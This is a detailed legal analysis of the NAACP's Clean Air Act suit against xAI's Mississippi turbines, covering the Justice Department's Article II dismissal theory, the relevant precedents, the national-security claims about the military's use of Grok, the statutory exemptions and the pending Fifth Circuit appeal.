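The Justice Department also argued that Article II of the Constitution supports a right to dismiss the NAACP's suit. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the President (the Vesting Clause) and requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" (the Take Care Clause). In its June memorandum, the department argued that a private group uses the President's power when it pursues penalties that the President's officials oppose.

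### Penalties as public punishment

The department argues that any penalties would be a public punishment, like a fine, because the money would go to the Treasury and not to the NAACP's members. Someone has to decide whether a company deserves punishment before asking a court to impose it, and officials often decide against it even when they think the company broke the law. The department says this decision belongs to the executive branch in civil cases as well as criminal ones. If the NAACP can seek penalties anyway, the executive's decision not to seek them has little effect.

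The department argues that the President is free to decline to pursue a violation, "assuming any occurred", so its argument does not depend on xAI having obeyed the law.

The department based this freedom partly on *In re Aiken County*, a 2013 case about a proposed nuclear-waste site in Nevada. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote that Congress may not require the President to prosecute a particular kind of offense. No other judge joined that part of the opinion. And § 7604 does not require the President to prosecute anyone, since EPA can let the NAACP sue alone. The department answers that the executive could then stop the suit only by bringing a case it does not want. That puts pressure on the executive, but less than an order to prosecute would, because the executive can still decline to sue.

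State enforcement poses a difficulty for the theory, because MDEQ's officials do not answer to the President either. The department argued that states are different because the federal government has used state officers, with the states' consent, since its founding, and because EPA supervises the states by approving their plans and sometimes overriding their permits. It said private enforcement under the Act has no comparable history or federal control.

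### A doubt instead of a ruling

The government relied on constitutional avoidance and did not ask Brown to declare § 7604 unconstitutional. Under that doctrine, courts prefer a plausible reading of a statute that avoids serious constitutional doubt, without having to decide whether the doubt is justified. So the department needed to show only that citizen suits over the President's objection raise a serious constitutional question, which is much easier than showing that they violate the Constitution.

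Avoidance would also have given the government a more useful result. A ruling against § 7604 would have ended citizen suits that the government supports or doesn't mind, including suits that bring penalties into the Treasury at little public expense. A right to dismiss would have let officials stop the suits they dislike and allow the others to continue. A week after the June motion, Steve Vladeck, a legal scholar who writes a newsletter about the Supreme Court, described it as an objection to all citizen suits under the Act. The department's reasoning may support that broader objection, but its request was narrower.

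Avoidance works only if the statute can bear the preferred reading. The department cited *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018) for the duty to "shun" readings that raise serious constitutional doubts. But in that case, the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had used avoidance to add a six-month limit to immigration-detention laws that contained no such limit. Adding a right to dismiss to § 7604 looks like a similar mistake.

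### The precedents and which ones bind Brown

Brown must follow the holdings of the Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit, but not concurrences, dissents or the decisions of other appeals courts. The cases that matter most to the constitutional argument are *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, *Seila Law v. CFPB*, *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* and *Environment Texas v. ExxonMobil*.

| Case | Result | Effect on Brown |
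|---|---|---|
| *Laidlaw* (Supreme Court, 2000) | Citizens have standing to seek penalties payable to the Treasury | Binding on standing; no ruling on Article II |
| *Seila Law* (Supreme Court, 2020) | The President must be able to remove the sole head of a consumer-finance agency | Binding on that kind of official; no ruling on private suits |
| *Riley* (full Fifth Circuit, 2001) | Private fraud suits on the government's behalf do not violate Article II | Binding on those suits, and the closest precedent on Article II |
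| *ExxonMobil* (full Fifth Circuit, 2024) | A large Clean Air Act penalty survived | No majority opinion on Article II |

*Laidlaw* began with a hazardous-waste incinerator that discharged too much mercury into a South Carolina river. Environmental groups sued under the Clean Water Act, and the trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800. The company argued that a payment to the Treasury would do nothing for the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that penalties deter future violations and so help people who use the river. The Justice Department accepts that this holding binds Brown but has reserved the right to argue on appeal that *Laidlaw* was wrongly decided.

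Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority in *Laidlaw* but wrote separately that private suits for public fines raise "difficult and fundamental questions" under Article II. He thought the Court should answer them in a later case because the parties had not focused on the issue. The department's memorandum borrows his wording but goes further, saying it is "highly doubtful" that Article II permits what the NAACP is doing.

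The department took its most memorable language from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined. Scalia called a citizen plaintiff "a self-appointed mini-EPA" and the arrangement "constitutionally bizarre". He did not decide the Article II question either, because nobody had argued it.

Scalia's complaint is also a problem for the government's reading of the Clean Air Act. He objected that officials could block a citizen suit only by suing the polluter themselves, which deprived them of the choice not to sue at all. He thus read the Clean Water Act's citizen-suit section, which has a very similar intervention clause, much as the NAACP reads § 7604. If officials could have intervened and dismissed the case, he would have had far less reason to object. His dissent supports the constitutional doubt, but it undermines the claim that courts can avoid that doubt by finding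 a right to dismiss in the statute's text.

The *Laidlaw* majority called Scalia's worry "overdrawn", partly because the Justice Department had supported that citizen suit from the beginning. The government can fairly say that this reason does not apply to the NAACP's suit.

In *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court held that a law letting the President remove the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for cause violated Article II. In explaining how powerful the director was, the Court described seeking large penalties from private parties "on behalf of the United States" as "a quintessentially executive power". The department applied that description to the NAACP's suit because the penalties would go to the Treasury.

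But the NAACP, unlike the bureau, is not part of the government. To address this difference, the department quoted *Ellis v. Gallatin Steel*, in which the Sixth Circuit wrote that citizen plaintiffs sue for "society as a whole" rather than for themselves. That decision does not bind Brown, and the statement fits poorly with § 7604, which lets a person sue "on his own behalf".

*Riley* is the most useful binding precedent for the NAACP. A nurse accused a Houston hospital and others of defrauding federal health programs and sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf. The government did not take over the case. The full Fifth Circuit upheld the law, concluding that Article II does not make lawsuits by the executive "the exclusive means of enforcing federal law".

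The department distinguished *Riley* on two grounds. Relators' suits go back to the Founding era, while the department found no example from that era of private citizens seeking penalties that go only to the Treasury. The government also keeps control over relators' suits, including the power to dismiss them. These differences are real, but another one favors the NAACP. A relator sues in the government's name over the government's losses, which seems closer to exercising executive power than suing over polluted air in one's own neighborhood. Still, the reasoning in *Riley* is broad enough that Brown would have needed a good reason to limit it to fraud cases.

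*ExxonMobil* shows how divided the Fifth Circuit is. According to Vladeck, an Exxon complex in Baytown, Texas, accumulated more than 16,000 days of Clean Air Act violations over eight years. A citizen suit led to a $14.25 million penalty. When the full court reviewed the case in 2024, Judge Jones, in a dissent joined by seven other judges, warned that citizen suits could "usurp" the executive's responsibility for prosecution.

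Judge Davis, joined by six judges, saw no Article II problem in the Exxon suit for three main reasons: the Act sets clear limits on what citizens may do, the United States supported the suit, and Congress wanted citizens to enforce the law. The department replied that the second reason does not apply in Southaven, where the United States opposes the suit. Davis's other two reasons apply to the NAACP as much as to the groups that sued Exxon. Still, judges who found the government's support important might vote differently if the government objects.

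The department also counted Justice Samuel Alito among the justices who have questioned citizen suits, citing an opinion he wrote in a 2015 case about Amtrak's role in setting performance standards for passenger trains. The case bears on whether private bodies may hold government power, but it did not involve a citizen suit.

### Personal remedies and the request for an injunction

A rule that only the executive may enforce federal law would threaten many ordinary lawsuits. Workers sue employers under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and businesses sue cartels under antitrust law, whether or not the government brings a case. The department said it has no general objection to those suits, even when Congress allowed them to supplement government enforcement. It distinguished them by what the plaintiff receives. A worker can recover a job and lost pay, and a business can recover three times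 its losses, but the Clean Air Act provides no compensation to the NAACP's members.

The distinction makes sense for penalties, but it is less clear-cut than the department suggests. Two-thirds of an antitrust award goes beyond the plaintiff's loss and serves mainly to punish and deter. Another part of the Civil Rights Act, Title II, bans discrimination in restaurants and hotels and lets private plaintiffs win an injunction but no damages. The Supreme Court wrote in 1968 that someone who wins such an injunction acts partly as a "private attorney general", the same term the department uses for the NAACP. If Title II suits are constitutional because the plaintiff personally benefits from the injunction, it is hard to see why the NAACP's request for an injunction is different. Its members live near the turbines and would breathe less pollution if xAI had to shut them down.

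The department answered that the injunction makes no difference. It argued that the constitutional doubt about penalties is enough to justify reading a right to dismiss into the Act. Once that right exists, the department said, it covers the entire action, including claims that would have raised no such doubt by themselves.

This is a roundabout way to end a request for an injunction. If penalties payable to the Treasury are the problem, a court could refuse them and let the rest of the suit continue. The department did not address this option, even though citizen suits under the Clean Air Act worked without penalties from 1970 until Congress added them in 1990. It could have argued that any suit to enforce the Act, whatever the remedy, takes away the President's choice to leave a violation alone. But civil-rights and antitrust suits take away the same choice, so the department's assurances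 about those suits would then be harder to believe.

### xAI's attack on the citizen-suit provision

xAI asked Brown to go further than the government did. It argued that the citizen-suit provision itself violates Article II, and that it also violates the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing government power to private parties. If xAI was right, the NAACP's case would fail even if the government had supported it.

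The leading private nondelegation case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers, together with the miners' representatives, agree on wages and hours that bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck this down because it let some businesses regulate their competitors. Four years later the Court approved a revised coal law under which industry boards only proposed prices and a government agency made the decisions.

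Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, applied this doctrine to citizen suits in *TN Riverkeeper v. Luttrell PLF Memo in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), written for a Tennessee town that an environmental group had sued under the Clean Water Act. The foundation argued that private parties may advise and assist an agency that supervises them, but may not exercise government power themselves. It said a citizen plaintiff seeking public penalties fails that test because no agency directs the case. Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, reports that xAI made many similar points in Mississippi.

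The government and xAI both start from the premise that seeking public penalties is executive power. The government would keep § 7604 but add a veto over citizen suits. Under xAI's theory, at least the penalty suits would be invalid without such a veto, including those that EPA supports. The government's position would also weaken xAI's argument that Congress gave away executive power, because the government would have considerable control over private enforcers if it could dismiss any citizen suit it disliked.

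The comparison with *Carter Coal* has an obvious weakness. The coal producers could make rules that bound their competitors, but the NAACP can only ask Brown to rule against xAI, and she decides whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay.

The challengers would say that the power to start a case matters in itself because a defendant has to pay lawyers and faces penalties large enough to encourage a settlement. Tennessee Riverkeeper, the Alabama-based nonprofit that sued the Tennessee town, had filed 31 Clean Water Act suits since 2010, by Phillis's count. Sean Radomski, one of the foundation's lawyers, argued that government enforcement is better because "the government remains accountable to the people". That is a reasonable policy argument, but anyone with a right to sue, including the civil-rights plaintiffs Radomski says he would leave alone, can impose legal costs on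 a defendant.

### Replies from the NAACP and from scholars

The day after the June motion, the NAACP publicly called the executive-power claim an attempt to take power from communities, the courts and Congress (NAACP's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026)). In court, it relied on the Act's text and the common-law tradition of private enforcement.

Vladeck distinguished relators, who pursue the government's claims, from citizen plaintiffs, who pursue their own. In his view, the NAACP's claim never belonged exclusively to the executive, so the President has nothing to take back. He also noted that district courts had uniformly upheld citizen-suit provisions against Article II challenges.

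The history is less one-sided than either camp suggests. Many experts told Phillis that private people have often enforced American law, which the challengers dispute. Early statutes let informers sue for penalties, but informers usually kept part of the money, which gave them a personal stake. The department says the NAACP has no comparable interest in the penalties. Yet it would be strange if the Constitution favored a plaintiff who keeps part of the money over one who leaves it all to the public. The history seems to show that the executive never had sole power to enforce the law, but not that Congress could create this exact kind of suit.

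Nicholas Almendares, a law professor at Indiana University, also criticizes the government's position but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions give it better support. In Notice & Comment's *The Unitary Executive’s Collision Course*, he traces the position to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the President must control all executive power. The Court had just strengthened that theory in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which went against the independence of federal agencies. According to Almendares, the Court wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

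Almendares finds it hard to see how citizen suits could escape that reasoning, since Congress created them partly so that enforcement would not depend on the President. But the sentence he quotes is about agencies, and a court could accept it and still hold that a private plaintiff does not execute the law. Almendares and Vladeck therefore disagree less about what the law has been than about how the current Supreme Court would rule.

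### Brown's answers in October

When Brown rejected the avoidance argument on 19 October, she did not need to decide whether § 7604 is valid, because the government had asked only for an interpretation.

xAI's motion required that ruling. On 30 October Brown held that the provision "does not violate Article II of the Constitution or the private nondelegation doctrine", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026). She reasoned that citizen plaintiffs do not exercise executive power because they sue for themselves, in their own names, and "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves", as Stan quotes her.

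The nondelegation claim also fails under that reasoning, because Congress cannot have delegated a government power that the plaintiffs do not use. The government's narrower argument seems to fail too, because if the NAACP is not exercising the President's power, an objection from the President does not change that.

Brown's reasoning is most vulnerable on penalties. *Laidlaw* supports her statement that penalties redress harm to the plaintiffs, but that case was about standing, and the department had asked her not to extend it to Article II. The two questions are different because a plaintiff can have a real interest in a punishment that only the government may seek. A burglary victim, for example, may benefit greatly from seeing the burglar in prison but has no right to conduct the prosecution.

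*Riley* supports the result more firmly, because the Fifth Circuit held there that private people may bring civil suits to enforce federal law, even in the government's name. A court bound by *Riley* could reach a different result for the NAACP only by treating the history of fraud suits, or the government's control over them, as essential. Brown's conclusion is therefore sound under current precedent, though a court free to reconsider that precedent might disagree.

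### Challenges in other courts

The most closely watched challenge to private enforcement has been *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a Florida case in which a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, sued medical companies under the False Claims Act, accusing them of cheating Medicare. Judge Kathryn Mizelle dismissed the case in 2024. She held that a relator, the private person who sues on the government's behalf, is an "officer of the United States" and must be appointed by the government under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Her ruling was the only one to hold the Act's private suits unconstitutional, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

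The Eleventh Circuit reversed Mizelle on 1 September 2026. An officer must exercise significant authority and hold a "continuing" position, and the court found that relators do not hold one. Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) summarizes the court's reasons: a relator's work depends on a single case, brings at most a single payment, and does not pass to a successor as a government office would. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected similar challenges, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

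The decision would help the NAACP if xAI argued that citizen plaintiffs are unappointed officers, since the NAACP's role also lasts for one case and brings no payment beyond legal costs. It does not help much with the claims that Brown decided. The Eleventh Circuit sent the arguments about the Vesting and Take Care Clauses back to Mizelle, who had not ruled on them. It also left open whether the executive keeps enough control over relators, which is the issue closest to the one in Mississippi, although Akerman notes that "control" came up repeatedly at the oral argument.

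The Fifth Circuit may reach the question sooner in *United States ex rel. Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*. A medical practice that lost a Medicare fraud trial argues that relators' suits violate Article II. If *Riley* bars that argument, the practice wants all the court's judges to consider the case. Dinsmore reports that two of them have recently expressed doubts about *Riley*. The Justice Department has joined the case to defend the False Claims Act. This is consistent with its position on xAI, because it says the Act's history and the government's power to dismiss relators' suits distinguish relators from citizen plaintiffs. But if the Fifth Circuit overruled *Riley*, the NAACP would lose its best binding precedent.

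A similar case, *Penelow v. Janssen Products*, is before the Third Circuit, which heard arguments in March 2026 and then sent the parties to mediation. Supreme Court Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote in 2023 that there are "substantial arguments" against relators' suits under Article II. But the Court declined in May 2026 to hear a case that could have raised the issue.

Courts have had fewer chances to consider the argument in environmental suits. Phillis counted four pending federal challenges to citizen suits in early August 2026, including xAI's. The challengers hoped to win in some courts and create a disagreement between appeals courts that the Supreme Court would want to resolve. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he would once have put their chances close to zero but now thought their success "not implausible".

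In one of the cases, Tennessee Riverkeeper accused the town of Springfield, Tennessee, of letting raw sewage into a creek. Willson (2026) reported in *Tennessee sewage case could reshape who polices polluters* that observers thought the Pacific Legal Foundation was preparing the case for the Supreme Court. But Riverkeeper dropped the suit in August without answering the constitutional challenge, the foundation announced (Pacific Legal Foundation, 2026). Riverkeeper had already withdrawn its suit against Luttrell, the other Tennessee town, a few weeks after the foundation became involved. Neither case produced a ruling that the foundation could take to a higher court, but it says it will keep bringing the challenge for other towns and businesses.

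## The national-security and economic reasons given for dismissal

The constitutional argument would apply to any citizen suit that the President opposed. The Justice Department explained the government's opposition to this one by pointing to the military's use of Grok in the war with Iran. With the June motion, it filed a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". It also filed Governor Reeves's letter about Mississippi's economy and cited several presidential policies on energy and AI.

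### The Stanley declaration

Stanley said that only four of the leading proprietary models, including Grok, can support national-security work. He also called Grok one of three models suited to "mission-critical operations" on the Pentagon's Secret and Top Secret networks, according to the Justice Department's memorandum. The military uses a version called the Grok Gov Model, which he said has features "found in no other frontier AI model". Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products.

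Stanley's main example is Operation Epic Fury, the administration's name for the war against Iran that began in late February 2026. The military uses the Grok Gov Model within its Maven Smart System, which supports targeting. He wrote that US forces were able to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", and he credited the Grok Gov Model with making this efficiency possible.

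It is unclear how much of this was due to Grok. In its memorandum, the Justice Department wrote that Grok, "through" Maven, enabled the strikes. But eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* gives the same quotation with Maven as the subject. Maven is a larger system that previously ran on Anthropic's Claude. eWeek also notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently.

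If Stanley meant the first days of the war, Claude may have done some of the work he credits to Grok. In March, Anthropic sued the government, alleging retaliation for its speech. Its complaint, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) reposted on 9 March, described Claude as "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified system. Stanley wrote under oath and was in a better position to know than Anthropic, which was repeating reports. But the passages the government quotes don't date the 96 hours or estimate how many targets the military could have struck without Grok.

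### Whether the military's Grok needs these turbines

The lawsuit depends more on whether the military would lose Grok if the turbines stopped than on Grok's military value. Stanley addressed this only conditionally, writing that many of the Pentagon's tools would suffer severely if it could not deploy, refine and upgrade the Grok Gov Model because of "either limitations in energy supply or limited reserve compute capability". He gave the limits the NAACP requested as an example. His argument assumes that a shutdown in Southaven would leave the military short of computing power, which the government needs to prove.

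The quoted passages contain no information on whether the Grok Gov Model runs at Colossus 2 or how much of that data center's capacity the military uses. In September, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) described a motion in which the administration called the data center itself critical to military efforts. That is closer to the necessary claim, but the data center could be critical because engineers train new models there, even if the military runs its own copy of Grok elsewhere.

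Cutting the power to Colossus 2 would not switch off the version of Grok the Pentagon already uses if the Pentagon runs it in a similar way to how the government runs Claude. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* reports that Anthropic gave a court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the government has deployed it in its own secure systems. The Pentagon's arrangement with xAI could be different, so this is only an analogy.

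A shutdown could still delay improvements. In the January announcement from Governor Tate Reeves's office, Musk described the Colossus sites as "training compute", meaning computers for building new models. Stanley's reference to refining and upgrading the model fits that description. Delaying the next version would harm the military, but in a different way from losing a targeting tool in the middle of a war.

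xAI went further than Stanley when it told Brown in June that a sudden loss of power would largely stop Grok from functioning. The company knows its own systems, though it also has the most to lose from an injunction. Its statement was about Grok in general, and millions of people use Grok as a chatbot. If xAI had less electricity, it could presumably cut back the chatbot or the training of new models before it cut military work. The government has not explained why that would be impossible.

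The shortage would also be temporary. Mississippi Today reported, citing court documents, that the permanent plant will be ready early in 2027, and the agreed order already requires all the trailers to stop by July 2027. The security argument therefore concerns xAI's power supply in the months before the permanent plant can take over, and some of the temporary turbines have to stop during those months anyway.

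The government's language has nevertheless become stronger. In June, the Justice Department wrote that the turbines power AI innovation that "supports" military operations. In its October crossclaim, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, it wrote that this innovation "is essential to" those operations, but it cited the same declaration from June.

### The governor's letter and the President's policies

In his letter of 29 May, Reeves wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment in Mississippi data centers would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers. He said that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". He also warned that the lawsuit would upset the balance between federal and state authority in the Clean Air Act.

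Mississippi has a large stake in xAI, whose investment Reeves had called the largest economic development project in the state's history. But the $20 billion is the value of the whole investment, while the NAACP is asking Brown to stop a set of temporary turbines until they have permits. The permanent plant already has a permit. The NAACP also says the turbines power Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee, so some of the immediate disruption would be there. To show how much an injunction would hurt Mississippi's economy, Reeves would need to estimate how many jobs depend on running the temporary turbines before they are permitted.

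The presidential policies are more general still. The Justice Department cited three documents signed by President Trump:

- Executive Order 14156 of January 2025 declared a national energy emergency and called the expansion of energy infrastructure "an immediate and pressing priority".
- Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
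- National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June 2026, ten days before the motion, criticized earlier administrations for slowing the military's adoption of AI and creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

The department also cited an EPA initiative that includes support for AI, and a December 2025 memorandum telling EPA's enforcement staff to consider executive orders. Together these documents are good evidence that the administration wanted more AI and more power plants well before the NAACP sued, but they do not exempt anyone from needing an air permit. Both executive orders direct officials to carry them out "consistent with applicable law", which includes the Clean Air Act.

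Either side could cite the memorandum on vendors. If only three models are suitable for classified networks, losing one would make the Pentagon more dependent on the other two. But a military that avoids relying on a single vendor should be able to manage for a while if one vendor's data center is short of power.

The Justice Department therefore concluded that no penalty or injunction against xAI would be "consistent with federal policy and the public interest". Balls and Strikes, a legal commentary site, objects that the Clean Air Act is itself federal policy, which Congress enacted after making its own judgment about the public interest. This is the main weakness in the government's appeal to "policy", because the President can set priorities for the agencies he runs but cannot repeal a permit requirement that conflicts with them.

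### Reasons that the court may not review

The Justice Department told Brown that these reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case". It argued that the government's decision to end the suit was enough, and that a judge has no authority to ask whether the decision was a good one. If so, the government would have had the same right to dismissal without Stanley's declaration, or with a much worse reason. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, told the Associated Press that the department was claiming it could dismiss a lawsuit "on any ground and all grounds", ABC News reported.

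The department probably had practical reasons for including the national-security and economic arguments anyway. A judge may be more willing to recognize a new power if its first use seems important, and an appeals court might allow dismissal only when the government gives a reasonable explanation. The declaration is also useful evidence against an injunction.

Brown did not need to assess the security claims in October either, because she ruled that citizens may sue when governments decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason," which includes military needs. The security and economic reasons therefore made no difference to dismissal under her theory or the government's.

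### Where national security could count

The security claims become relevant if Brown considers whether to stop the turbines. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), hardship to the other side and the public interest can defeat a request for a preliminary injunction even if the plaintiff will probably win the case.

In *Winter*, environmental groups said the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California was harming whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts ordered the Navy to turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. Senior officers explained in sworn declarations how this would disrupt exercises in hunting submarines. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction, writing that judges owe "great deference" to the military's professional judgment about the importance of a military interest, and that the Navy's need for realistic training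 plainly outweighed the harm the groups alleged.

*Winter* helps the government considerably. Brown will probably accept Stanley's view that Grok is valuable to the armed forces, since a judge has little basis for disputing it. Under *Winter*, the government also doesn't have to prove that the turbines comply with the law, because the Court ruled for the Navy without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law.

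But the restriction in *Winter* applied to the Navy itself, and the officers described how it would affect exercises they were responsible for, whereas an injunction in Southaven would apply to a private supplier. Whether the Grok Gov Model would lose computing power depends on xAI's electricity supply and on which work the company chooses to cut, and neither is a matter of military judgment. The NAACP can accept everything Stanley wrote about the model's value and still dispute that stopping the turbines would hurt the military. The Court also cautioned in *Winter* that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", which here include the health of people living near the plant.

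Judges sometimes reject security claims for lack of evidence. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the government argued that the company's "hostile manner" created a risk that it would sabotage national-security systems. The court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction and called the government's position "deeply troubling", Mondaq reports. The ruling suggests that the government needs evidence for each step of its argument, including the link between the turbines and the military. But that dispute concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so it is no guide to how Brown should weigh air pollution against computing.

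Brown could issue an order short of a complete shutdown, such as requiring xAI to apply for permits, shutting down the dirtiest turbines first, or allowing enough of them to run for military work. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs and other ordnance into the sea near Vieques, Puerto Rico, without a Clean Water Act permit. The trial judge ordered it to apply for one but let the training continue in the meantime, and the Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do so. The NAACP could respond that the judge in that case found no measurable harm to the water, whereas its members say the turbines threaten their health.

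National security is less relevant to penalties, because they would not turn off any turbines. A company with xAI's resources could presumably pay them and keep Grok running. Brown could still consider the military's needs when setting them, under the Act's instruction to consider other factors "as justice may require".

### The exemptions in the Clean Air Act

Congress anticipated that pollution rules might sometimes conflict with urgent national needs, and wrote several exemptions into the Act. The June memorandum cites none of them. Three are relevant here, although the third is for energy emergencies and requires a governor to act as well as the President:

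| Provision | What it can exempt | What officials must find | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. § 7412(i)(4) | Any stationary source, from the standards for hazardous pollutants | The technology to meet the standard is not available, and an exemption is in the interests of national security | Two years, renewable |
| 42 U.S.C. § 7418(b) | A source belonging to the federal executive branch | An exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States" | One year, renewable |
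| 42 U.S.C. § 7410(f) | A stationary source that burns fuel, from parts of a SIP | There is an energy emergency, with high unemployment or a loss of household energy supplies near the source | Four months |

The first exemption could cover a private plant, but only for the NAACP's third claim, which concerns formaldehyde and other hazardous pollutants. The claims about the ordinary construction permit and the PSD permit arise under other parts of the Act. The requirement that the necessary technology be unavailable is also a problem, because companies already fit gas turbines with catalysts that break down formaldehyde. President Trump has interpreted this requirement generously, however. In 2025 he declared such technology unavailable for many coal-fired power plants and chemical factories and exempted them. He might be willing to exempt xAI too, but the exemption covers only stationary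 sources, and xAI's main defense is that its turbines are mobile.

Stanley's phrase "paramount national security" resembles the test in § 7418(b), but that exemption does not seem to cover the Southaven plant. MZX Tech, a private company, owns and runs the plant, and selling AI services to the Pentagon does not make the company part of the executive branch. The same subsection also lets the President exempt equipment that the armed forces own or operate if it is "uniquely military in nature", but commercial gas turbines on a private site would not qualify.

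The energy-emergency exemption requires more than the President's declaration of an energy emergency and the governor's support for xAI. The plant's owner must apply, the public must have a chance to be heard, and the governor must find that people near the plant are losing their jobs or their household energy. A shortage of electricity for training AI models is not one of those grounds. The President would also have to make a new determination under the Clean Air Act, because he made his 2025 declaration under a different law.

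These exemptions make the government's claimed right to dismiss harder to defend. Each has a time limit and requires a specific finding, and the President must report to Congress when he uses either of the first two. The Justice Department wanted to end the NAACP's claims permanently without meeting any of these conditions. It could reply that an exemption changes what a company must do, whereas dismissal only stops one plaintiff from suing and leaves EPA free to enforce the rules later. The difference would be small in this case, since neither EPA nor Mississippi intends to require xAI to get permits for these turbines.

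### The charge of favoritism

The NAACP's lawyers say national security is a pretext. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's enforcement director, called the June motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" from pollution laws. In Earthjustice's October statement on Brown's ruling, she said the administration had "gone out of its way to shield Elon Musk's company".

Musk has unusually close ties to the President. ABC News reported that he spent more on Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor, led the administration's cost-cutting effort in early 2025 and was giving money for the 2026 midterm elections. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, also holds federal contracts worth billions of dollars. SpaceX first sold shares to the public on Friday, 12 June, and the Justice Department filed its motion the following Monday. The timing is weak evidence of a favor, however, because Brown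 had set the 15 June deadline in May.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said that enforcing federal law is ultimately the job of the executive branch, "not private interest groups". The Justice Department also said that Mississippi was responsible for the plant's permits and had decided that the plant needed none. In a separate statement, it said that burdensome regulation, including private environmental lawsuits, can threaten technological growth, energy independence and national security. These reasons are consistent with policies the administration had announced long before the lawsuit, and would apply equally to an AI company whose owner had given Trump nothing.

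The security argument that the government cannot risk a temporary shortage of computing power for Grok is less convincing because the administration was willing to give up Anthropic's Claude. By Anthropic's account, Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model when the government turned against the company. But losing Claude may be why the Pentagon now needs Grok so much.

The public evidence does not establish that Musk's donations or friendship with Trump caused the intervention. A better test would be whether the government makes the same effort for a company without such ties when a citizen suit threatens its power supply.

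## The appeal, the government's claim against the NAACP and where the case stands

The June motion was still pending in August 2026, and the hearing on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction was due on the 24th. Brown told the lawyers in a telephone conference that month that she intended to deny the government's request for dismissal, Moltzen reports. She did not put this in a written order. The hearing did not take place on 24 August, according to the investment platform Webull, which cites the court docket, and Brown indicated that she would schedule one in October.

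The government now knew how Brown was likely to rule but had no ruling to appeal. Because it was still not a party, it also could not take part while the NAACP and xAI prepared for the hearing. On 1 September it asked her to rule by 10 September or pause the case so that the government could go to the Fifth Circuit. In that motion, which Moltzen quotes, the government said the United States "has already suffered harm by being excluded from the proceedings". Brown did not rule by that date. On 18 September the government appealed, calling the lack of a ruling a "constructive denial" of its motion to intervene. The appeal is number 26-60806 in the Fifth Circuit.

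### An appeal before any ruling

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1291, a party to a federal lawsuit normally cannot appeal until the final judgment. The Fifth Circuit makes an exception when a judge refuses to let someone intervene as of right. That person can appeal immediately, because the refusal ends the case for them. Constructive denial extends this exception to a judge who never rules on the request, since the judge could otherwise prevent an appeal by doing nothing.

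The Fifth Circuit has been receptive to such arguments. In 2024 business groups asked a Texas judge for an urgent injunction against a federal cap on credit-card late fees. When the judge did not rule in time, they appealed, and the Fifth Circuit treated the delay as an effective denial. But that cap was about to take effect, whereas the Justice Department had chosen the 10 September deadline itself. Three months is also not especially long for a contested motion. The federal courts list undecided motions publicly only after six months. The injunction hearing was a better reason for urgency, because the government wanted to present its own evidence there.

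It is also unclear what Brown said in August. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that she had stated her intent to deny intervention, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Moltzen, writing after the October 19 order, says Brown intended to deny dismissal. The government had asked for both in one motion, which may explain the confusion. The difference matters because the government could have immediately appealed a refusal to let it join, but might not be able to do so with a refusal to dismiss the NAACP's suit. Brown ultimately let the government join, so either she changed her mind or xAI's description was inaccurate.

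In her October order, Brown called the appeal premature because her remarks at the conference were not a ruling. That matters because a valid appeal takes the disputed issue away from the trial judge until the appeals court has finished with it. In the late-fee case, the Fifth Circuit held that the Texas judge lost the power to transfer the lawsuit to another court once the groups appealed. If the September appeal was valid, Brown may have had no power to decide the June motion in October. The government could challenge her order on that ground, but it would also be challenging the part that let the government into the case.

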